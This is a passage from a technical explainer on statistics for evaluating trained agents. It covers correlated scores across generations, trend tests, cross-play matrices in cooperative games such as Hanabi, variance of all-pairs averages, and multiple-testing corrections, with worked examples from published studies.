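If each generation keeps a fraction ρ of its predecessor's deviation from the lineage's long-run average and adds independent random variation, scores k generations apart have correlation ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.8, the correlation between the first and tenth generations' scores is still 0.13.

If n scores are independent and each has variance v, their average has variance v/n. Linked scores add a covariance for every pair, and n − k pairs lie k generations apart, so the variance becomes

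(v/n) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], with k running from 1 to n − 1

Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores whose average would be equally precise. When n is large, the bracket approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which gives the usual approximation:

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For ten generations with a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive generations, the approximation gives an effective sample size of 10 × 0.2/1.8, or 1.1, while the full formula gives 1.8. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correct standard error is 3.7, but treating the scores as independent gives 1.6.

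| Generations | Correlation ρ | Approximation | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 11.1 | 11.6 |

The approximation is poor for short lineages and high correlations, where it can fall below one. Climate researchers have the same problem with daily temperatures, since cold days tend to follow cold days. *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean* (Zwiers and von Storch, 1993) uses the approximation only for long series and raises any estimate below 2 to 2.

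The full formula is also unreliable for a short lineage, because the researcher has to estimate ρ from the same few scores. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (2019), on trials that follow a single patient, gives the bias of the usual estimate as about −2ρ/(m − 1) for m observations. Ten generations with a true correlation of 0.8 would therefore give an estimate of about 0.62 on average, and the approximation would count the lineage as 2.3 independent scores instead of 1.1. Subtracting an average calculated from the same data lowers the estimate further. When Zwiers and von Storch simulated series with no real difference, the t-test with an estimated effective sample size rejected the null hypothesis too often. It worked as intended only when the effective sample size was above roughly 30, which takes about 270 generations at ρ = 0.8.

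Another, simpler method is to keep only observations far enough apart to be nearly independent. If the correlation between adjacent generations is ρ = 0.8, the correlation first drops below 0.1 at a distance of 11 generations, so a lineage of ten generations supplies one observation.

Both formulas assume a series that fluctuates around a constant average. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), on fluid simulations, applies the full formula only after cutting off the start of each series, where the simulation has not yet settled. A lineage that is still improving has not settled, so its effective sample size in this sense is not defined. The formulas also assume that the effects of early chance events fade. If an early accident permanently commits a lineage to one strategy, the lineage is one observation of what the method can do, however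 long it runs.

### Too few lineages and too few generations

An experiment can have too few lineages, or too few generations in each, and the two shortages undermine different claims.

A few lineages give only weak evidence about a training method's average result, its advantage over another method, or how often it fails. One lineage followed for 500 generations can show that a behaviour is possible and how long it took to appear in that lineage, but another might take ten times as long or never develop it.

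A short sequence of generations gives only weak support for claims about the long run, such as that progress has stopped, that one method will stay ahead, or that a behaviour will never appear. Fifty lineages of five generations each can give a precise average for generation 5, but they contain no data on generation 50. Likewise, Saad Saoud's experiments with walking robots, which used 30 evolutionary runs per encoding, support conclusions about generation 90 but not about which encoding would perform best after 10,000 generations.

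### Olson's swarming prey

The computer scientist Randal Olson's blog post *Evolution isn't over until you click stop* describes a case with too few generations. Olson simulated the "selfish herd", the biologist W. D. Hamilton's idea that animals form groups because each one is safer with others between itself and the predator. He let the prey evolve under three kinds of attack to find out which ones favoured swarming.

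Each prey animal has a genome that encodes its controller, and its fitness is the number of time steps it survives. A generation lasts 1,000 steps. The prey move freely for the first 250, then an attack kills one every four steps. In the random-attack treatment, the program picks a random point in the space and kills the nearest prey. In the random-walk treatment, each attack comes close to the previous one, as if a predator were following the group. In the outside treatment, the predator always approaches from the edge.

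Olson ran the simulations for 1,200 generations, his usual length. Outside attacks selected strongly for swarming, and random-walk attacks selected for it weakly. Under random attack the prey were not swarming, and the change in density since generation 1 was not statistically significant. Olson was ready to conclude that random attacks do not select for swarming, although this went against most people's intuition about the theory.

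A colleague who worked on a long-term evolution experiment asked whether the runs were long enough. Olson added 800 generations, mainly to satisfy him, and the change was significant at generation 2,000. A run to 10,000 generations showed that what had looked like a plateau was the start of a slow climb. Swarming became visible to the eye after about 20,000 generations, roughly 20 times as long as in the other two treatments.

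*Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (2013), by Olson, David Knoester and Christoph Adami, is the paper behind the post. It reports 40,000 generations with 100 replicates per treatment. In the accompanying dataset, Olson and Knoester store each replicate in its own file under its own random seed, so the replicates are 100 separate lineages. The paper measures swarm density as the average number of prey within 30 virtual metres of each other, and counts 15 or more as cohesive swarming. Under random attack, prey took "upwards of 5,000 generations" to swarm cohesively, compared with fewer than 1,000 under the other attacks. This figure is less precise than the 20,000 in the post but compatible with it, since the average density at generation 5,000 was 11.19, below the cut-off.

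That average had a margin of ±2.58, which is two standard errors. With 100 lineages, this implies a standard deviation between lineages of about 13, which is larger than the average. Because density can't be negative, many lineages must have hardly grouped while some already swarmed strongly, and a researcher who ran only one lineage could have seen either.

#### Would more runs have revealed it?

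More lineages at 1,200 generations could have corrected part of the conclusion. If density was already rising slightly by then, as the later curve suggests, enough lineages would have made the rise significant. But adding lineages would have been an inefficient way to detect it. If the first experiment also had 100 lineages, extending them all by 800 generations would take as much computing as running 67 new lineages for 1,200 generations. The new lineages would shrink the standard error by only 23%, which would make the change significant only if it was already about 1.5 standard errors or more.

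Even a statistically significant rise in density at generation 1,200 would have been tiny, and longer runs would still have been needed to tell whether density would level off at once or keep climbing for tens of thousands of generations.

Extra lineages would help more if swarming appears suddenly, for example through a rare mutation. If each lineage had the same small chance of starting to swarm in every generation, and the average wait were 20,000 generations, about 6% of lineages would be swarming by generation 1,200. With a hundred lineages, a plot of each one would show about six swarming, even if the average barely moved. The wide spread at generation 5,000 suggests that the lineages did not all improve at the same pace, but the averages in the post do not show whether any had started to swarm by generation 1,200.

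A team that extends its runs whenever the result is not significant, and stops once it is, gets several chances at a false positive, so it should fix the endpoint in advance. Olson's conclusion does not depend on the borderline test at generation 2,000, because density kept rising long afterwards.

In the paper's second experiment the predators evolved too, and for computing reasons these runs lasted only 1,200 generations. When a predator's success did not depend on how tightly the prey grouped, the prey dispersed, with an average density of 3.9. To check this result, the researchers ran 30 replicates of that treatment for 10,000 generations, and the prey still dispersed. This is much better evidence than the original runs, but 10,000 generations are not enough to show that the treatment "never evolves swarming behavior", as the paper states. In Olson's account, swarming under random attacks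 took about twice that long to evolve, although in a different simulation.

### Successive populations of trained agents

Neuroevolution can run for thousands of generations because each one takes little compute. When each generation is a full round of reinforcement learning, experiments typically run for five.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained five generations of agents at DeepMind. The agents played a huge variety of games in simulated 3D worlds, such as hide and seek or capture the flag, and were tested on games they had not seen in training. The researchers picked the best agent from each generation's population and used it as a teacher for the next generation to imitate, as an additional player to train with, and as part of the standard for judging later agents during training.

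On the fixed test set, the best agent after two generations earned some reward on 91% of tasks, and its 10th-percentile score, which measures how it does on its weakest tasks, was 23% of a reference level. By generation 5 these figures were 95% and 82%. But the researchers also changed the training setup between generations. The first two generations learned under a special reward that encourages exploration, and the team selected agents by the share of tasks on which they earned any reward. From generation 3 onwards, agents learned from the ordinary reward and the team used a different selection rule. Meanwhile the teacher improved and the pool of opponents grew. The rise from 23% to 82% therefore reflects all these changes together, and it is impossible to tell from the scores by generation how much each one contributed.

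Stooke and colleagues tested some of the causes in separate experiments that removed one component at a time. They also kept training generation 4 alongside generation 5, to check whether the newer agents were better only because training had continued for longer. Generation 5 overtook generation 4 even at equal training time. This controls well for training time, but it compares only two populations from a single lineage. The shaded bands in the plot span the best and worst agents of each population. They do not show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole process, because the agents in each population learned from the same teacher, and copies of the better agents replaced the worse ones during training. Each agent trained on eight of Google's specialised processors for billions of steps, so repeating the process would take a lot of computation.

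Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) used much smaller tasks in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, which let them repeat their experiments. They asked whether agents can accumulate skills over generations, as human cultures do, and beat an agent that learns alone for just as long. In one version of the experiment, every generation starts from random weights and trains in an environment where it can watch agents of the previous generation act. The chance of seeing them falls steadily from 100% to zero during training, so the new agents must learn to act alone.

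They compare G generations of T training steps each with a single lifetime of G × T steps, and average all results over 10 seeds.

| Task | Length of the single lifetime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence (guess a hidden string of digits) | 5 generations | Agents ahead after one generation of accumulation |
| Goal Sequence (visit goals in a hidden order) | 4 generations | Accumulating agents ahead |
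| Travelling salesperson (find a short route between cities) | 5 generations | Agents ahead after two generations, with less improvement afterwards |

This design separates the effect of passing on skills from that of extra training time. The first generation, which has no useful agent to watch, also acts as a control for starting from scratch. If each seed covers a whole sequence of generations, each task has ten independent lineages, so its sample size is ten rather than 50.

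The "same total experience" of G × T steps counts only one agent per generation. Each generation is actually a population of four agents in Goal Sequence, five in Memory Sequence, and either five or eight in the travelling-salesperson task, where two parts of the appendix disagree. In Goal Sequence, the next generation watches only the best performer. Part of the advantage could therefore come from training several agents and picking the best, unless the single-lifetime agents had the same benefit.

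Cook and colleagues have a second version in which the weights stay frozen, each generation is one episode, and generations differ only in the contents of the agent's memory. Because these generations all use the same trained network, they provide even less evidence about what a repeated training run would produce.

### Testing for a trend

Suppose a lineage scores 50, 54, 55, 61 and 60 over five generations. The best-fitting straight line rises by 2.7 points per generation, with a standard error of 0.55, which gives a t-statistic of 4.90. Fitting two parameters, the slope and the starting level, to five points leaves three degrees of freedom. The critical value is then 3.18, so the slope is significant (p = 0.016).

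That p-value is valid only if the scores scatter independently around the line, and scores from linked generations do not. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, simulated series of 100 points with no trend. A standard trend test at the 0.05 threshold found a trend about 30% of the time when neighbouring deviations had a correlation of 0.5, and more than half the time when the correlation was 0.9. The problem gets worse as the series gets longer.

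In the extreme case, each generation starts exactly where the last one ended and adds a random step up or down, with no tendency to improve. Nelson and Kang (1983) found in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that a straight line still explains about 44% of the variance of such a series on average, whatever its length. Such a lineage will therefore often appear to have a trend.

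The remedy is the same as for episodes, but with one number per lineage instead of one per run. That number can be the slope across generations, the final-generation score, or the change from the first generation to the last. Separate lineages remain independent even when the generations within each lineage depend strongly on one another.

Suppose the team trains four more lineages and fits a line to each, and the five slopes are 2.7, 0.3, 1.9, −0.8 and 1.4 points per generation. Their mean is 1.1, with a standard error of 0.61, a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.8 and a p-value of 0.15. The first lineage alone appeared to prove that the method improves its agents from one generation to the next, but the five together are not enough to tell whether it does. To compare two methods, the team would compute one slope per lineage for each method and apply Welch's test or a permutation test to the two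 sets of slopes.

A formula shows what more lineages and more generations each contribute. Let ω be the standard deviation of the true slopes across lineages, and let s be the standard deviation of the scores around each lineage's own line. If that scatter is independent, L lineages of G generations give an average slope with variance

ω²/L + 12s²/(L × G(G² − 1))

More generations rapidly shrink the second term, because a longer line gives a more precise slope, but they do not change the first term. With ω = 1 and s = 2, five lineages of five generations give a standard error of 0.53. Doubling the generations lowers it to 0.46, while doubling the lineages lowers it to 0.37 with the same total number of generations. If deviations carry over from one generation to the next, extra generations help less than calculated here.

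A slope is the wrong summary when progress is far from linear. Olson's prey barely changed for a thousand generations and then improved, so comparing their final scores would describe them better than an average rate would.

### A line through five points

Extrapolating a trend requires more evidence than detecting one. In the example, the 95% interval for the first lineage's slope runs from about 0.9 to 4.5 points per generation. For generation 20, the line predicts a score of 102, with a 95% range from 72 to 132. If the scores are percentages, a score of 102 is impossible.

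The range is also too narrow because it depends on the straight line continuing, which the five scores can't confirm. A curve that rises towards a ceiling of 64 and closes 30% of the remaining gap in each generation fits them slightly better than the line does (the squared errors add up to 8.0, against 9.1). The curve and the line differ by about one point at generation 5 and by 38 points at generation 20. Choosing between them would require scores from later generations.

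Real lineages can level off. In the travelling-salesperson task of Cook and colleagues, most of the improvement came in the first two generations. In the DeepMind experiment, the share of test tasks on which the agent earned any reward rose from 91% after generation 2 to 95% after generation 5, and could not have risen further because the remaining tasks were impossible even for a human. Extrapolating from a flat stretch is no safer than extrapolating from a rising one. A line through the first 1,200 generations of Olson's random-attack prey would have wrongly predicted no swarming at generation 20,000.

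## Agents that are scored by playing one another

Each score so far has measured a single agent, but in a two-player game the score depends on both players, and an agent that does well with one partner may do badly with another. This can happen even when both agents have learned the game, because separate training runs can settle on incompatible conventions. Measuring a method therefore means pairing agents from its different runs, and the usual standard error for the average score of those pairings is wrong.

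### Runs that settle on different conventions

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) show the problem with a small game. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, without communicating, and both receive the same payoff.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
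| Agent plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers usually train agents for such games by self-play, where the agent practises with a copy of itself. The two copies can agree on action 1 or on action 2, and either choice earns 2. The game favours neither action, so about half of all runs will settle on each. Every run then scores exactly 2 in self-play, and a researcher who looked only at those scores would see no variation between runs.

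When agents from two different runs meet, half the time they have the same convention and score 2, and half the time they don't and score −2, so they average 0. An agent that always plays action 3 scores only 1 in self-play, but it also scores 1 with every other partner. It ranks last in self-play, although it is the best agent when the partner is unknown.

Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with an unfamiliar partner and no chance to adapt. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents learn to pick one of the nine and score 1 with themselves, but two separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The paper proposed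 a training method called other-play, in which the agent's partner sees the game with its interchangeable parts randomly relabelled. The agents then can't rely on a convention for choosing among the nine equal levers, so they learn to pick the tenth.

Researchers measure how well separately trained agents cooperate by building a cross-play matrix. They train m agents and pair each one with every agent, including itself. The entry in row i and column j is the average score when agent i takes the first seat and agent j the second. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the usual cross-play score is the average of the off-diagonal entries.

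Self-play and cross-play scores can differ greatly in real games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and the maximum score is 25. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a standard algorithm, using four runs per setting. With a low entropy bonus (a reward for keeping the choice of action random during training), the two-player agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, and the three-player agents averaged 24.76 and 3.57. With a bonus five times as large, the two-player agents averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. The two-player self-play scores alone would have suggested that the two bonuses worked equally well.

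With only a few runs, the problem can also go undetected by chance. In the three-action game, four runs all settle on the same action one time in eight, and the cross-play average is then a perfect 2, although its true value is 0.

### One agent affects a whole row and column

Suppose five agents play one another. Every pair among the first four scores 20, and every pair that includes the fifth scores 10. Six of the ten pairs score 20 and four score 10, so the average is 16. Without the fifth agent, the average is 20. The four low scores all come from one training run, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence about the method.

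Each of m agents is in 2/m of the pairs. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and reported the cross-play average with and without the worst agent.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (the base algorithm) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
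| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

In the auxiliary task, the agent also predicts which of its cards it can play or discard. The change from 17.65 to 21.09 implies that the worst agent trained this way averaged only about 0.5 points with its 11 partners. All 12 agents scored close to 24 in self-play, so its low score came from conventions that did not work with those of its partners, not from poor play.

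The worst agent in a group is also a product of the training method, so an average without it is a less demanding test of that method. Reporting both averages, as Hu and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on one run. Using both techniques beat using the auxiliary task alone by 4.4 points with all agents included and by 1.4 points without the worst agent from each group.

Political scientists have the same difficulty with data on pairs of countries. A change of leadership in one country can affect its relations with all the others, and an analysis that treats each pair as independent counts that event many times. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) reanalysed published studies of this type and found that the reported standard errors were about half what they should have been. Two thirds of the significant results remained significant after the correction.

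### The variance of an all-pairs average

The size of the error depends on how much of the variation in pair scores comes from individual agents. Let the score of a pair be the average over the two ways of seating its agents. Two quantities then determine the variance of the cross-play average:

- ζ₂ is the variance of the score of a randomly chosen pair.
- ζ₁ is the variance of an agent's average score over all the partners it could meet. It also equals the covariance between two pair scores that have one agent in common.

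If a pair's score were a constant plus one contribution from each agent, ζ₂ would be twice ζ₁. Variation specific to the pairing, such as a clash of conventions, adds to ζ₂ but not to ζ₁, so ζ₁ is at most half of ζ₂.

Forkel and colleagues treat evaluation noise as negligible because their program plays 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second, while training one agent takes days.

With m agents there are m(m−1)/2 pairs. A given pair shares one agent with 2(m−2) other pairs, and each of those adds a covariance of ζ₁. Pairs with no agent in common are independent and add nothing. The variance of the average is therefore

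[ζ₂ + 2(m−2)ζ₁] / [m(m−1)/2] = [4(m−2)ζ₁ + 2ζ₂] / [m(m−1)]

Hoeffding (1948) named averages of this type U-statistics in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. Ferguson's (2005) lecture notes, *U-Statistics*, give the same formula.

The naive calculation treats all the pair scores as independent, which leaves out the ζ₁ term. The true variance is larger by a factor of 1 + 2(m−2)ζ₁/ζ₂. Suppose m is 10 and ζ₁/ζ₂ is 0.25, so that half of the variation in pair scores comes from the agents' general ability to cooperate and half from the particular combination. The factor is then 1 + 2 × 8 × 0.25 = 5, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In practice, the 45 scores also vary less among themselves than independent scores would, because they share agents, and this raises the standard error's factor from 2.2 to about 2.3.

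More agents make the naive calculation worse. At the same ratio, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 3.2 with 20 agents and by a factor of 5 with 50. As agents are added, the true standard error shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of agents, while the naive one shrinks in proportion to the number itself.

Many papers also count each pair twice, once for each seating, because the matrix has m(m−1) off-diagonal entries. If the seating hardly affects the score, this divides the naive standard error by a further √2. The Hanabi results above seem to contain this mistake. Hu and colleagues report 17.65 ± 0.69 for the agents with the auxiliary task, and treating all 132 entries as independent gives almost exactly 0.69.

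#### When agents differ only in convention

The three-action game is a special case because an agent's average score over all possible partners is 0, whichever action it has settled on. Therefore ζ₁ is 0 and ζ₂ is 4. Pair scores that share an agent are then uncorrelated, and the naive variance is correct on average if each pair counts once.

The naive interval is still unreliable. With four runs, the cross-play average can take only three values: −0.67 when the runs split two and two, 0 when they split three and one, and 2 when they all agree. When they all agree, every pair scores 2, so any standard error computed from the scores is zero. Ferguson calls a U-statistic with ζ₁ = 0 degenerate, and the usual normal approximation fails for it even in large samples.

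### Disjoint pairs or all pairs

Forkel and colleagues point out the flaw in the naive standard error and propose a simple remedy in which each agent plays in only one pair, so agent 1 meets agent 2, agent 3 meets agent 4, and so on. The pair scores then share no agents and are independent, so the ordinary mean and standard error apply. A t-test or a permutation test works on them as it does on one number per run.

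Using only disjoint pairs leaves most pairings unused. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but at most five of them can be disjoint from one another. Playing the other 40 takes almost no extra compute once the agents are trained. For ten agents with ζ₂ = 16 and ζ₁ = 4, the calculations compare as follows.

| Average and error calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Five disjoint pairs | 1.79 |
| All 45 pairs, correct formula | 1.33 |
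| All 45 pairs, treated as independent | 0.60 |
| All 90 matrix entries, treated as independent | 0.42 |

The all-pairs average is more precise than the average over disjoint pairs, which would need 18 agents to match it. For a fixed number of agents, the all-pairs average is never less precise. For example, there are 945 ways to split ten agents into five disjoint pairs. Each split gives an unbiased average with the same variance, and the all-pairs average is the mean of all 945, so its variance cannot be larger. *Advanced Statistical Theory*, the lecture notes of Rinaldo and Mesner (2016), gives the same bound in general form. The two methods are equally precise only when ζ₁ is exactly half of ζ₂. A pair's score is then the sum of two individual contributions, and further pairings of the same agents add no information.

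The usual average is therefore still fine to report, but its error bar is wrong. Two methods give a better error bar, and both treat the agent as the unit of analysis.

The jackknife leaves out one agent at a time, along with its row and column, and recomputes the average from the remaining agents. If U₍ᵢ₎ is the average without agent i and Ū is the mean of these m values, the estimated variance is

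((m−1)/m) × Σ (U₍ᵢ₎ − Ū)²

A quicker way to get the same standard error is to average each agent's scores over its partners, take the ordinary standard error of those m averages, and multiply it by 2(m−1)/(m−2). The multiplier is a little over 2 because one agent's luck affects its partners' averages as well as its own. In the example with five agents, the averages are 17.5 for the four good agents and 10 for the bad one. Their ordinary standard error is 1.5, so the jackknife standard error is 1.5 × 8/3 = 4.0. The naive standard error from the ten pairs is 1.6.

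The jackknife tends to overestimate uncertainty. *Network resampling for estimating uncertainty* (2022) describes a version for networks that leaves out one node at a time, and reports that under some conditions its variance estimates are too large on average. For the ten agents in the table, the jackknife would give about 1.41 on average, while the true value is 1.33.

The jackknife standard error is also never smaller than the change from dropping any single agent. Dropping the worst agent moved one of the Hanabi averages from 17.65 to 21.09, so its standard error is at least 3.4, five times the printed 0.69. For SAD with other-play, it is at least 3.0, compared with a printed 0.65. Errors of this size are too small to explain the main finding of Hu and colleagues, that other-play raised the cross-play average of the base algorithm from 2.5 to 15.3, but they could explain the 4.4-point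 advantage of combining other-play with the auxiliary task over using the auxiliary task alone.

The other option is to bootstrap whole agents and rebuild the matrix from each resample. Some agents will appear twice, and the program has to leave out the pairings of an agent with its own copy because those are self-play scores. With ten agents, these make up about one pairing in ten. In Hanabi, where self-play scores are near 24 and cross-play scores can be near 2, including them would badly distort the result. The bootstrap also makes intervals too narrow when there are few agents, as it does with few runs.

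None of these methods can compensate for having very few agents. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) develops a corrected standard error for regressions on pairs of units and tests it in simulations with 20 to 150 units. The uncorrected standard errors greatly understated the variability, while the corrected ones became reliable at about 50 to 100 units. Experiments with trained agents usually have between four and twelve agents.

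Training time usually limits the number of agents. In the study by Forkel and colleagues, one two-player Hanabi run took more than 40 hours on a graphics processor, and one run of a competing method took more than 240. Splitting four agents into disjoint pairs would have given only two scores, and a 95% interval from two scores extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the mean. Partly for this reason, and partly to match earlier papers, they kept the naive standard error for their main Hanabi results.

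The best cross-play average with one network design was 24.45 ± 0.02, compared with the previous record of 24.30. With four agents, the naive standard error can be about three times too small if most of the variation comes from individual agents. The 0.15 improvement would then be about two standard errors. A second set of four runs with another network design averaged 24.46, which makes the improvement more credible than either set would alone.

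### Agents from different implementations

Runs that differ only in their seed share the same code, but zero-shot coordination is meant for agents built by separate teams, who would each write their own code from the same description of a method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences in code matter for other-play in Yokai, a recent benchmark game for cooperation. They created 22 implementations by varying details that a description often leaves open, such as the type of network, the learning-rate schedule and how the initial weights are set. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, for a total of 176 agents.

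Wolski and colleagues discarded the eleven implementations whose agents had an average self-play score below 5. Among the other eleven, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17) between agents from the same implementation and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) between agents from different implementations. Wolski and colleagues conclude that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between implementations, at least for this game and this method.

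Because the study discarded half of the implementations, it shows only that other-play agents cooperate about equally well across implementations when both implementations are competent. This does not mean that two teams who implement other-play independently will end up with agents that cooperate. If the teams chose at random among the 22 implementations, both would have a competent one less than a quarter of the time.

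The filter is still defensible because each team can measure its agent's self-play score without contacting the other team, and a team with a poor score would probably notice and change its settings before using the agent. The claim then depends on teams doing this, and the main result should include the share of implementations discarded.

Wolski and colleagues follow the disjoint design of Forkel and colleagues, so each seed's agent plays one partner from each implementation, including its own. Each of the eleven implementations therefore has four independent pairs of its own agents, or 44 in total. There are 440 pairings between implementations if every pair of implementations contributes eight, but they come from only 88 agents, and pairings that share an agent are not independent. The between-implementation interval is about a third as wide as the within-implementation interval, which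 is roughly what treating all 440 pairings as independent would produce. In the worst case, the correct between-implementation interval would be about three times as wide as the one reported, from 4.55 to 5.15.

The two averages are close, but their intervals allow a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 points in either direction. The intervals do rule out a loss of half a point or more from mixing implementations. Claiming that the two are practically equal would require an equivalence margin chosen in advance.

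In one of the retained implementations, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents. If every seed played every other, 18 of the 28 pairs (64%) would include at least one weak agent. Wolski and colleagues warn that weak agents would be overrepresented in these pairings, but a random disjoint pairing includes the same share on average. Any one disjoint pairing has either two or three affected pairs out of four, depending on which agents meet, and averaging over all pairs removes this variation. However, the weak seeds distort the naive standard error of the all-pairs average, which treats 18 low scores from three agents as separate observations.

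### Competitions between training methods

In competitive games, agents trained with method A play against agents trained with method B, and the score records who won. Each row of the score matrix corresponds to an agent from method A, and each column to an agent from method B. A single strong agent therefore affects every score in its row or column.

*Neuroevolution Arena*, by Ge and Cheng (2026), is a simulated world of this type. Up to 10,000 cells live on a grid, each with its own small neural network, and they gather energy, reproduce and fight. Ge and Cheng compared three ways of changing the networks over time: evolution alone (EvoEvo), reinforcement learning during each cell's life (RLRL), and a mixture in which evolution changes some layers and learning changes the others (EvoRL). They tested each method with a small and a wide network, for six conditions in total. They did three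 training runs of 50,000 generations per condition and saved one controller from each, 18 in all.

Ge and Cheng then froze the controllers and let them compete. In a two-way match, 600 cells of one condition shared the grid with 600 of another for 5,000 steps, and the condition with the larger population over the match won. They ran 135 of these simulations, covering 15 pairs of conditions, three pairings of controllers for each pair, and three starting contexts for each pairing. Further tests brought the total to 198, but Ge and Cheng state that the sample is three runs per condition, not 198 repetitions.

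Only 4 of the 15 pairs of conditions had the same winner in all three matches between controllers. If the conditions were identical and each match were a coin toss, three tosses would agree a quarter of the time, so about 3.75 of the 15 pairs would be unanimous by chance. Three of the four unanimous results were losses by EvoEvo with the wide network, which won only 2 of its 15 matches. The data therefore give some reason to think that this condition is weak, but hardly any reason to pick a best one.

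Ge and Cheng also report that the order of the three training methods reverses with the size of the network. EvoEvo beat EvoRL and RLRL with the small network, and RLRL beat the other two with the wide one. Most of these results are two wins to one. Three matches without a tie always have a majority winner, and two identical conditions would split them two to one three quarters of the time. Three runs per condition are therefore too few to establish the reversal, though it may be real.

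Training fitness would have given yet another ranking. Among the small networks, EvoEvo had the lowest fitness at the end of training, about 150,000, compared with 335,000 for EvoRL and 299,000 for RLRL. But small-network EvoEvo won 11 of its 15 matches, more than any other condition. Training fitness measured how long cells lived and how often they reproduced among cells from their own run, which is a poor guide to how they would do against cells trained separately.

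Two of the three starting contexts allowed the cells to cooperate, and the third allowed them to attack. The contexts were labelled as seeds, but they changed the rules of contact between cells, so the average over the three gives cooperation twice the weight of attack. The same side won in all three contexts in only 17 of the 45 matches between controllers.

#### Matching opponents by run number

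The main flaw in the design, which Ge and Cheng acknowledge, is the choice of opponents. Each run of one condition played only the run with the same number in each of the other conditions. The run numbers are arbitrary, and three controllers can be matched with three others in six ways, so a result of two wins to one could change with a different matching.

They propose that every saved controller should play every controller of the other condition, which means nine matches per pair of conditions instead of three. A formula shows how much this would help. Let α² be the variance that comes from the luck of method A's runs, β² the same for method B, and ε² the variance that belongs to the particular combination of controllers. With three runs per method, the variance of the average result is

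- (α² + β² + ε²)/3 when run numbers decide the opponents
- (α² + β²)/3 + ε²/9 when every controller plays every opponent

Full crossing cuts the last term to a third and leaves the others unchanged. It would have taken 405 two-way simulations instead of 135, with no extra training. If the outcome depends mostly on how particular controllers interact, this is a large improvement for little extra computation. If it depends mostly on whether a run happened to produce a strong controller, nine matches are hardly better than three, and only more training runs will help.

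The nine results of a full crossing are not independent either, so the error bar must account for shared rows and columns. *Uniform inference for U-statistics of exchangeable arrays under degeneracy* (2026) compares two ways to do this. One is a jackknife that leaves out each row and each column in turn and adds the two variance estimates. The other squares the overall average and subtracts the average product of results that share neither a row nor a column. The second estimate is unbiased but can be zero or negative. In that case, the paper's procedure is not to reject the null hypothesis and to report the entire range of possible values as the confidence interval, which is reasonable given how little such a matrix can show.

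## Many tasks, tuned settings and selected runs

The tests and error bars described so far are valid when a researcher fixes one comparison in advance and reports it whatever the result. In most experiments with trained agents, a team tests on several tasks, tries several settings, saves many checkpoints and decides when it has enough runs, often making some of these choices after seeing scores. Each choice adds another way for two equal methods to look different by chance.

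### The best of several equal results

Suppose a team trains five agents with one method and reports only the best score. If Φ(x) is the probability that one normally distributed score falls below x standard deviations above the mean, the probability that all five do, and therefore the best one, is Φ(x)⁵. On average, the best score is then 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

| Equal results to choose from | Average of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
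|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If a team reports the best of five runs of its method against a single baseline run, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, its method will lead by 11.6 points on average even if the two methods are identical. For self-improving language-model agents, Zeng and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.1 points between single scores. Picking the best of five would then produce an average lead of 2.0 to 4.8 points, a range that includes the median published margin of 3.4. Picking runs could therefore explain a margin of that size, but this does not show that any team did so.

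If the team reports the best of five runs for both methods, the expected lead disappears. But the scores then describe the best run instead of a typical one, and the usual standard error of an average does not apply to them.

### Several tests at once

If a team compares two equal methods on ten tasks with independent runs and a 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Comparing every pair of five equal algorithms also takes ten tests. The tests share data because each algorithm appears in four of them, which lowers the chance to about 29% when there are many runs.

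The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a group of tests. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and a threshold of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most 10 × 0.005, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

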